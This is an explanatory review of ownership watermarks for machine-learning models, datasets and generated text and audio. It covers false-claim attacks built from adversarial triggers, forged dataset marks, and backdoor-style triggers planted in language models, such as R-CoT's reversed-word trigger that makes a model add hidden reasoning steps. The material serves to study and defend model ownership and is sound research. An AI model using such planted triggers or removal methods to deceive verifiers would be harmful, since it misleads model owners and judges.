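Under the 2018 paper's rule, the key must be public before anyone runs Verify. This rule is too loose, because a forger could fit a key to a released model, publish the key, then start a dispute and still satisfy the rule. The judge has to know that the key is older than the model, but the 2018 commitments cover only the triggers and labels, so they don't date the model. In Liu and colleagues' version, the owner also commits to the model and to their own identity, and the judge compares the dates of the two parties' commitments. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with such a timestamp.

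### The 2018 argument against false claims

A false claimant gets around the dates by registering early. The 2018 proof of non-trivial ownership is supposed to rule this out. The claimant has to commit to triggers and wrong labels in advance, so the proof only has to show that too few of them will match. It rests on three premises:

1. The owner draws triggers at random, so the claimant's set almost certainly doesn't overlap with the owner's.
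2. An accurate model gives wrong labels for at most a fraction ε of the triggers that have true labels.
3. The model labels meaningless triggers at random, so each matches with a probability of one over the number of classes.

If ε is below one half, neither kind of trigger can supply the share of matches that Verify demands, and the claim fails.

The commitments do their job here. The weak points are the assumptions about how models behave on the claimant's inputs.

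For meaningful inputs, the proof uses the model's accuracy. If accuracy is an average over all possible inputs, a model can be 99% accurate and still be wrong on all of 100 carefully chosen inputs. The same fact supports the 2018 paper's argument that the owner's own trigger set is too small to affect accuracy. The formal definition can also be read as requiring a high probability of a correct answer on each input separately, given the randomness in training. The proof would then hold, but real networks don't meet that requirement, because some inputs fool nearly every network trained for the same task.

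The assumption about meaningless inputs is also shaky. In *ChainMarks*, Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fed ten million random inputs to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The network put 99.6% of them in a single class and never used five of the ten classes. If a claimant committed to 100 noise images and gave them all the same label, a network like this one would match nearly all of the labels or nearly none. If each class were equally likely to be the dominant one, a false claim would succeed about one time in ten, whereas the 2018 definition requires that chance to be negligible.

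### Innocent models that pass the test

Liu and colleagues used adversarial examples to attack the assumption about meaningful inputs. These are images with small changes, hard for people to notice, that make a network give a wrong answer. They often transfer, meaning an image altered to fool one network also fools others it was never tested on.

The accuser trains a model on data like the future victim's, along with several more models for practice. For each trigger image, the accuser repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the error of all these models together, limiting how much any pixel can change. Under the 2018 scheme, the accuser can commit to whichever wrong label the altered image produces, rather than aiming for a particular one. The accuser then timestamps the commitment and waits for someone else to train a model. On CIFAR-10, making 100 triggers took 13.6 minutes, plus 18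 minutes to train each of ten practice models.

Whether the claim succeeds depends on the judge's decision threshold, and Liu and colleagues tried three ways of setting it. The most lenient to accusers is the highest trigger accuracy that any independent model reaches on honestly made triggers. The strictest is the lowest accuracy among copies derived from a marked model. The middle one averages over independent and copied models. These are the results for the 2018 scheme, with suspect models that the accuser had no part in making:

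| Suspect model | Its accuracy on the accuser's triggers | Lenient threshold | Middle threshold | Strictest threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 10% | 29% | 48% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 72.6% | 15% | 23.5% | 32% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 68.4% | 25.7% | 42.4% | 59% |

In the first two rows, the suspect model had a different architecture and different training data from the accuser's. The team could only query Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-analysis service. The Rekognition result is the least impressive because the task had only two possible labels, so random guessing would match about half the triggers.

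A judge could require more matches. A 90% threshold would have cleared the ImageNet model and Rekognition, though not the CIFAR-10 model, but it would also have cleared real copies in the table. On CIFAR-10, the model that wasn't copied matched almost twice as many triggers as the least faithful copy, so any threshold low enough to catch that copy would also flag the model that wasn't copied.

The accuser's model can be less accurate than the suspect model. On CIFAR-10, a model with 75.0% test accuracy was enough to exceed the middle thresholds against a suspect model with 86.3%. The accuser needs data from the same distribution as the victim's, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may protect models trained on rare or private data.

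They also tested five other schemes, including DAWN and entangled watermarks, and all of them failed at the middle threshold. They say the attack beat every scheme but one at the strictest threshold. Their figures are slightly less favourable, because the claim against DAWN on CIFAR-10, with a different architecture and different data, reached 69.3%, short of the 76% required.

Fingerprinting, which identifies a model by its existing behaviour without planting anything in it, has the same weakness. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes how an accuser can make a false claim that passes the timestamp check by registering the fingerprint evidence beforehand.

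*Membership is Ownership* (2026) limits the risk for diffusion models, a common type of image generator, with a statistical test. The test counts how many of the owner's training images the suspect model reproduces unusually well, using a threshold that an unrelated model should meet for one image in a thousand. It accepts the claim only if a count that high would arise by chance less than once in a million times. This makes an accidental false match very unlikely, but protection against a deliberate accuser depends on whether the one-in-a-thousand rate holds for images that the accuser picked.

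### What the remedies cost

The attack works because the accuser chooses the triggers, so Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge choose them instead. This is easy for the 2018 scheme, because the judge can pick a trigger set and give it to the owner, who trains the model on it. But every owner then has to get triggers from the judge for every model they release, although few owners will ever go to court. The change doesn't work for DAWN, whose triggers come from customers' queries.

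The judge could instead check triggers when a dispute arises, by training several independent models and trying the triggers on them. If all of these models look stolen too, the judge rejects the claim. A determined accuser could use repeated disputes to learn how the judge's models behave and design triggers that don't make them look stolen, so the judge would have to limit or charge for disputes. The check also depends on timestamps, because without them an accuser can query the suspect model and make triggers that fool only that model.

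Developers can also guard against false claims through adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples with their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, this cut the false claim's trigger accuracy from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it also cut the model's ordinary accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1% and made training 3 to 30 times longer. An innocent developer could still lose the case, because 32.5% is above the middle threshold of 29%, which Liu and colleagues consider the most sensible one in practice. An accuser can also make larger changes to the images, although a judge may then notice them.

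### Triggers from a hash chain

Choi and colleagues take the choice of triggers away from the owner without involving a judge in advance. The owner picks a secret seed K and applies a one-way function F, such as a cryptographic hash, again and again:

B_L = F(K), and B_{i−1} = F(B_i) for i from L down to 2.

Each B is a noise-like trigger image. The labels come from the owner's digital signature, written in a base equal to the model's number of classes so that each digit gives one label. To check a claim, a trusted verifier rebuilds the chain from the seed, queries the model and counts how many outputs match the labels.

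Both Fan's forger and Liu's accuser adjust images little by little until a network responds as they want. An image altered this way no longer fits the chain, and running the same search through a hash function is impractical, so a cheat can only guess seeds. Taking the labels from a signature also stops a cheat from giving every noise image the same label. An owner can also reveal triggers starting from B₁ and keep the later ones secret, because nobody can run F backwards. One seed can therefore support several rounds of verification, whereas the 2018 paper's simple method needed a separate backdoor for each.

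Choi and colleagues' decision threshold is much less convincing. They measure how often a model assigns noise to each class. For the classes that never came up in ten million tries, they continue testing until one does, which took another 11.5 million inputs on average. They calculate from these frequencies that 14 matches out of 100 are enough on CIFAR-10, with a risk of error below one in ten million.

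This calculation assumes that each class appears ten times among the 100 labels. But if a model puts nearly all noise in one class, a false claimant gets about as many matches as the signature has digits for that class. About one in eight random signatures has 14 or more such digits. Requiring 40 matches would reduce the risk to less than one in a trillion. Choi and colleagues expect genuine claims to match far more than 14%, giving 90% as an example.

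### Proofs that keep the key secret

ChainMarks, like the 2018 scheme, needs a trustworthy verifier, because its seed reveals every trigger. Adi and colleagues had left a practical zero-knowledge proof as an open problem. *ZKROWNN* (2023) presents what it describes as the first complete system for proving ownership of a neural network with such a proof. For its largest example, the proof is 128 bytes, anyone can check it in under a second, and the setup requires sending less than 16 megabytes.

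*Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes a one-time setup that turns the whole check, including the network's calculations on the secret trigger, into a cryptographic circuit and produces the keys for proving and verifying. In a dispute, the owner feeds the trigger into the circuit and gets a short proof that the mark is there. The proof reveals neither the trigger nor the model, and the owner can show it to any number of people.

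This solves the efficiency problem, but only for reading the mark. The 2018 sketch also included a step to show that most of the assigned labels were wrong. A proof that a secret input produces the right output doesn't establish when the claimant chose that input, or whether anyone planted the response. Someone who had found a key by Fan's or Liu's method could presumably produce such a proof just as quickly. Making the proof also requires the network's weights, because the circuit has to carry out the network's calculations. An owner who can only query a suspect service therefore can't make one.

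## From marked models to marked data, text and audio

Adi and colleagues marked a classifier whose entire training they controlled. Researchers have since marked datasets, models that write text or control robots, and generated text and audio. These marks can prove different things depending on where they are placed.

| Mark | What carries it | Who controls training | What the owner tests | What a positive result supports |
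| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model watermark | A trained model | The owner | The suspect model's response to triggers | The model is the owner's or a copy of it |
| Dataset watermark | Altered training examples | Whoever uses the data | Whether a pattern changes the suspect model's answers | Someone trained the model on the owner's data |
| Output watermark | Generated text or audio | The generator's developer, though many methods involve no training | A passage or a recording | It came from a generator that adds this mark |

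A later paper can cite the 2018 work without using its method, or use the method without adopting its security requirements.

### Marking a dataset

A research group that publishes a dataset for academic use may suspect a company of training a commercial model on it. The group can query the model but cannot control how the company trains it, so it can only alter the data before release.

*Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) adapts the BadNets attack to mark a dataset. The method stamps a pattern on 10% of the training images and relabels those images as a single target class. Unlike the 2018 trigger set, the pattern works on any image, so the owner can make new test images whenever they are needed.

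To test a suspect model, the owner takes m ordinary images from other classes and submits each one with and without the pattern. P_b is the probability that the model gives the target class for the plain image, and P_w is the probability for the stamped one. A paired t-test, which looks at the difference within each pair, then chooses between

H₀: P_w = P_b + τ and H₁: P_w > P_b + τ,

where τ is a safety margin of 0.2. If the test rejects H₀, the owner concludes that the model learned from the marked data. This takes the place of the fixed decision threshold in Verify. The test succeeds if

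√(m − 1) · (W − β − τ) > t · √(W − W²),

where W is the share of stamped images that the model puts in the target class, β is an upper limit on P_b, and t is the cut-off from the t-distribution. With 100 images, β at 0.1 and a 5% significance level, W only has to reach about 39%.

On CIFAR-10, marking the data with a small corner pattern lowered a ResNet-18's test accuracy from 92.13% to 91.92%. The model put every image with the pattern in the target class. The pattern raised the probability of that class by 0.99 on average, with a p-value of 10⁻¹³². The p-value was 1 for an unmarked model and for the marked model tested with the wrong pattern.

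The tiny p-value overstates the evidence. It accounts for chance in which 100 images the owner drew, but not for differences between independently trained models. If a pattern happened to push unrelated models towards the target class, the p-value would be just as small. A dishonest owner could search for such a pattern, much as accusers do when making false claims against models. The results on unmarked models are therefore more informative than how small the p-value is.

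The test is weaker when the suspect service returns only labels. In that case, Yiming Li and colleagues use a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the class numbers, so the result depends partly on how the classes are numbered. They advise choosing a target class near the middle of the list. A thief could also screen the data first. A training method that looks for poisoned examples found the marked images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but it failed on text and graphs.

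The paper does not cite Adi and colleagues among its 65 references. It takes its mechanism from BadNets and requires that the mark do little harm to accuracy, produce distinctive behaviour and escape notice. The 2018 scheme may have influenced it indirectly, because it compares its task with model ownership and cites the entangled watermarks of Jia and colleagues, who built on that scheme.

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Train on My Dataset?*, cite the 2018 paper as one of four references for the general idea of inserting backdoors. Their contribution is to avoid wrong labels, which data cleaning can catch. They slightly alter examples from the target class so that the usual features no longer help a model recognise them, then add the trigger and keep the correct label. The model comes to rely on the trigger instead. Marking about 1% of the data was enough in their tests on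 text, images and audio.

### Counterfeit dataset marks

In *Forging the Unforgeable*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) consider a company that trained on a marked dataset and wants to discredit the evidence. Once accused, the company searches the published data for marked images by analysing their fine detail. This search was more than 99% accurate for five of six marking methods and 90% accurate for BadNets. The company queries its own model with the images it finds to learn the target label, and trains a clean model on the remaining data.

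It then trains a small image generator to make a forged pattern. This pattern has to look different from the owner's, produce the same label in the company's model, and affect the clean model no more than the original does. On CIFAR-10, with BadNets marks and a ResNet-18, the owner's pattern gave a p-value of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷³ and the forged one 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷³. On an ImageNet subset marked with a faint line, the forged pattern worked on 86.9% of images and the original on 81.0%.

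Zhiying Li and colleagues also offer a theorem that any scheme relying only on a model's behaviour is open to forgery. The theorem assumes that the attacker can find a suitable pattern, so most of the evidence for the claim comes from the experiments.

Their definition of a dataset watermark makes the gap easy to see. It has two algorithms:

- Embed takes a dataset, a pattern, a target label and the share of examples to mark, and returns the marked dataset.
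- Verify takes a model, a pattern and a target label, and returns yes or no.

The 2018 definition also had KeyGen, whose commitments Verify checked. In the two-part version, anyone who turns up with a working pattern passes.

As a remedy, the paper proposes registering a hash of the pattern, on a blockchain or with a timestamping authority, before releasing the dataset. This closely resembles the 2018 advice on publishing the verification key. But the paper cites Fan and colleagues for ambiguity attacks and later work on graph networks for blockchain registration, not Adi and colleagues, so the resemblance isn't evidence of direct borrowing.

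A judge may not always need a timestamp. The published dataset contains thousands of images with the owner's pattern and none with the forged one. To explain this, the company would have to produce its own version of the dataset with the forged pattern, and the dispute would then depend on which version came first.

### Language models and robots

*R-CoT*, a 2026 paper on language models by Zhang, Li and colleagues, credits Adi and colleagues with introducing backdoor-based model watermarks, although another team also proposed the technique in 2018. It lists several extensions of the technique. EmbMarker protects services that turn text into numerical vectors. Double-I puts triggers in both the instruction and the input during a language model's fine-tuning. SEAL (2025) edits a model's internal representations to store a signature that chosen inputs reveal.

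In R-CoT, the trigger is "copyright" spelled backwards. When it appears in a maths problem, the marked model adds unnecessary checking steps to its written reasoning and then answers as usual. The 2018 method required a wrong label for every trigger, but a model marked with R-CoT can still answer correctly.

The owner trains this behaviour through rewards. For each problem x, the model writes K answers y₁ to y_K, and a function R scores them. Correct answers and tidy formatting earn points, as do extra checks in the right place when the trigger is present. Training minimises

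L(x) = −(1/K) Σ (R(yᵢ) − b) log π(yᵢ | x),

where b is the average score of the K answers and π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model writes yᵢ. This makes answers that score above average more likely. The model never gets a worked example of the extra steps to copy.

Zhang and colleagues trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On the test problems, the trigger worked 99.81% of the time for Llama and 100% for Qwen. The team then tried to weaken the mark with one pass of ordinary fine-tuning on varying amounts of another maths dataset. The detection rate never fell below 95.7% for Llama or 98.0% for Qwen.

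The Qwen result is more convincing. After fine-tuning on all the data, Qwen was still 85.3% accurate on problems with the trigger, down from 87.7%. Llama fell from 83.8% to 64.4%, so a thief would have had little use for the model whether or not the mark survived.

The false positive rate of 0% is much less reassuring than it looks, because it counts only how often marked models added the extra steps when the trigger was absent. Zhang and colleagues report no test on unmarked models. The owner checks a suspect model with both the trigger and a special system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question) meant to bring out the extra steps, so an unmarked model might add them just by following the prompt.

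The paper cites Adi and colleagues and uses their mechanism, but it leaves out most of their security framework. Its attacker knows neither the trigger nor the design of the mark, whereas the attacker in the 2018 paper knew exactly how the scheme worked. The paper also uses no cryptographic commitments and has no requirement like non-trivial ownership.

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, so a watermark that triggers a wrong output would make the robot move wrongly. In *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore keep the mark inactive while the robot works. The owner hides a fixed six-bit message in the training images and fine-tunes the model on them.

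To check a suspect model, the verifier replaces the projector, which passes visual information to the system's language model, and swaps the part that produces movements for a classifier that estimates whether the model carries the mark. Across three robot models, the classifier's average confidence was at least 99.7% for marked models and at most 0.6% for unmarked models or models trained with random messages. Task success changed by between −2.8 and +3.6 percentage points. Confidence stayed near 100% after further fine-tuning and after the team compressed the weights to four bits each.

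Such a detector can easily go wrong. In one of their control experiments, a classifier trained without a replacement projector gave an official unmarked model 98% confidence. Adding the projector cut this to 0.01%.

Sun and colleagues cite the 2018 paper as an example of embedding an owner's evidence during training, but their mechanism is very different. The trigger is a replacement part, and the verifier needs access to the suspect model's components, which a thief has good reason to refuse. The owner also has to train the detector on the finished model. Someone holding another person's unmarked model could presumably train a similar detector to identify it, so the owner would have to register the detector before releasing the model to rule this out.

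### Word choice in generated text

Marking the text a model generates is a separate task from marking the model. In 2018, Adi and colleagues distinguished their aim from that of Venugopal and colleagues, who had marked the output of translation systems in 2011.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a well-known method for watermarking text from language models in 2023. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Their method sorts the possible tokens into a green list and a red list, then raises the scores of the green ones before the model chooses. A detector that can reconstruct the lists counts the green tokens. If half of all tokens are green, 200 tokens of ordinary text should include about 100 green ones. If each choice were independent, 140 or more would occur by chance less than once in ten million times.

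This kind of watermark needs no trigger, because every long enough passage carries the signal. The check needs only the text, so a platform can run it without access to any model. But a positive result is not evidence of who owns the weights. Someone who steals a model can run it without the step that favours green tokens, and the text will carry no mark. Zhang and colleagues add that paraphrasing or translating the text weakens marks of this kind, which is one reason they put R-CoT's mark in the model's reasoning.

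### Audio and Adi's later work

Some audio models carry ownership marks much like those in Adi's 2018 paper. *Invisible Watermarking for Audio Generation Diffusion Models* (2023) uses infrasound or environmental noise as the trigger. *Copyright Protection in Generative AI* (2024), a survey, describes how the trigger makes the model produce a marked recording that can be used to verify ownership.

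Other methods mark every recording that a generator produces. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) introduced AudioSeal, which trains two networks together. One adds a faint signal to finished speech, and the other estimates whether the signal is present in each sixteen-thousandth of a second. The second network can therefore find a few seconds of cloned speech inside a genuine recording. An optional 16-bit message identifies the model version that produced the speech.

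AudioSeal depends on keeping the detector private. An attacker who has the detector's weights can add noise that raises the detection error by about 80% while the audio still sounds good. Adi is not one of AudioSeal's authors. The paper cites several of his audio papers but not the 2018 one.

AudioSeal marks the audio after the model has generated it, so anyone who downloads an open model can delete the line of code that adds the mark. San Roman, Fernandez and three colleagues, including Adi, put the mark in the training data instead (*Latent Watermarking of Audio Generative Models*, 2024). They worked with MusicGen, a music generator Adi had helped develop. It predicts sequences of audio tokens, which a separate decoder turns into sound.

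The team adapted AudioSeal so that its signal would survive conversion into these tokens, then marked 20,000 hours of licensed music and trained MusicGen on it. The model learned to produce marked music without any trigger. The detector recognised 98.6% of the smaller model's 15-second clips and wrongly flagged about 0.02% of unmarked clips. Listeners rated the music about as highly as music from a model trained on unmarked data. At least 95% of clips remained detectable when the decoder was swapped for another, though one replacement raised the false alarm rate to 4.3%.

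Fine-tuning did more damage. The team trained the smaller model on unmarked music for 20 passes, a tenth of its original training. The last column below measures how far the output is from the owner's music, so lower is better.

| Fine-tuning | Clips detected at a 0.1% false alarm rate | Distance from the owner's music |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.3% | 2.07 |
| Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 76.5% | 2.91 |
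| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 45.6% | 3.15 |
| Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.9% | 3.34 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9% | 3.74 |
| New model trained on the unmarked music | – | 3.84 |

The abstract reports detection above 75% after fine-tuning, but this holds only at the lowest rate. San Roman and colleagues argue that a thief gains little from the higher rates, because the resulting model is hardly better than one trained from scratch. But some of the increase in distance may reflect the change of music, and the thief needs only a tenth of the training. The mark looks weak by the 2018 standard of unremovability.

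The preprint doesn't cite the 2018 paper, even though Adi worked on both. It says the idea came from research on how marks in images and text pass from training data into a model's output. Its method has no trigger set, commitments or test for false claims. A shared author is therefore poor evidence that one method developed from the other.

Epple, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models*, tested the same mechanism for musicians, who don't control how the model is trained. They compared models trained on marked and unmarked music, and found that even some inaudible marks noticeably changed the output. But a musician who suspects that a model was trained on their work would usually have only that model, and no version trained on unmarked music to compare it with.

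Recent work has focused on making audio marks harder to remove. *Multi-bit Audio Watermarking* (2025) reports fewer errors on average than AudioSeal when reading 16-bit messages from music after filtering, compression and other attacks. *MusicMark* (2026) argues that training on marked data is expensive and may reduce quality. *LambdaMark* (2026) aims to protect recordings from voice cloning by adding a mark that models trained on them learn and reproduce. It puts the mark in features that represent the sound's content, because marks in the waveform share low-level structure that attackers can exploit.

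A neural codec compresses a recording and then regenerates the sound. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) reports that this process defeats watermarks more often than other realistic attacks do, even when developers have trained the watermarks to resist it.
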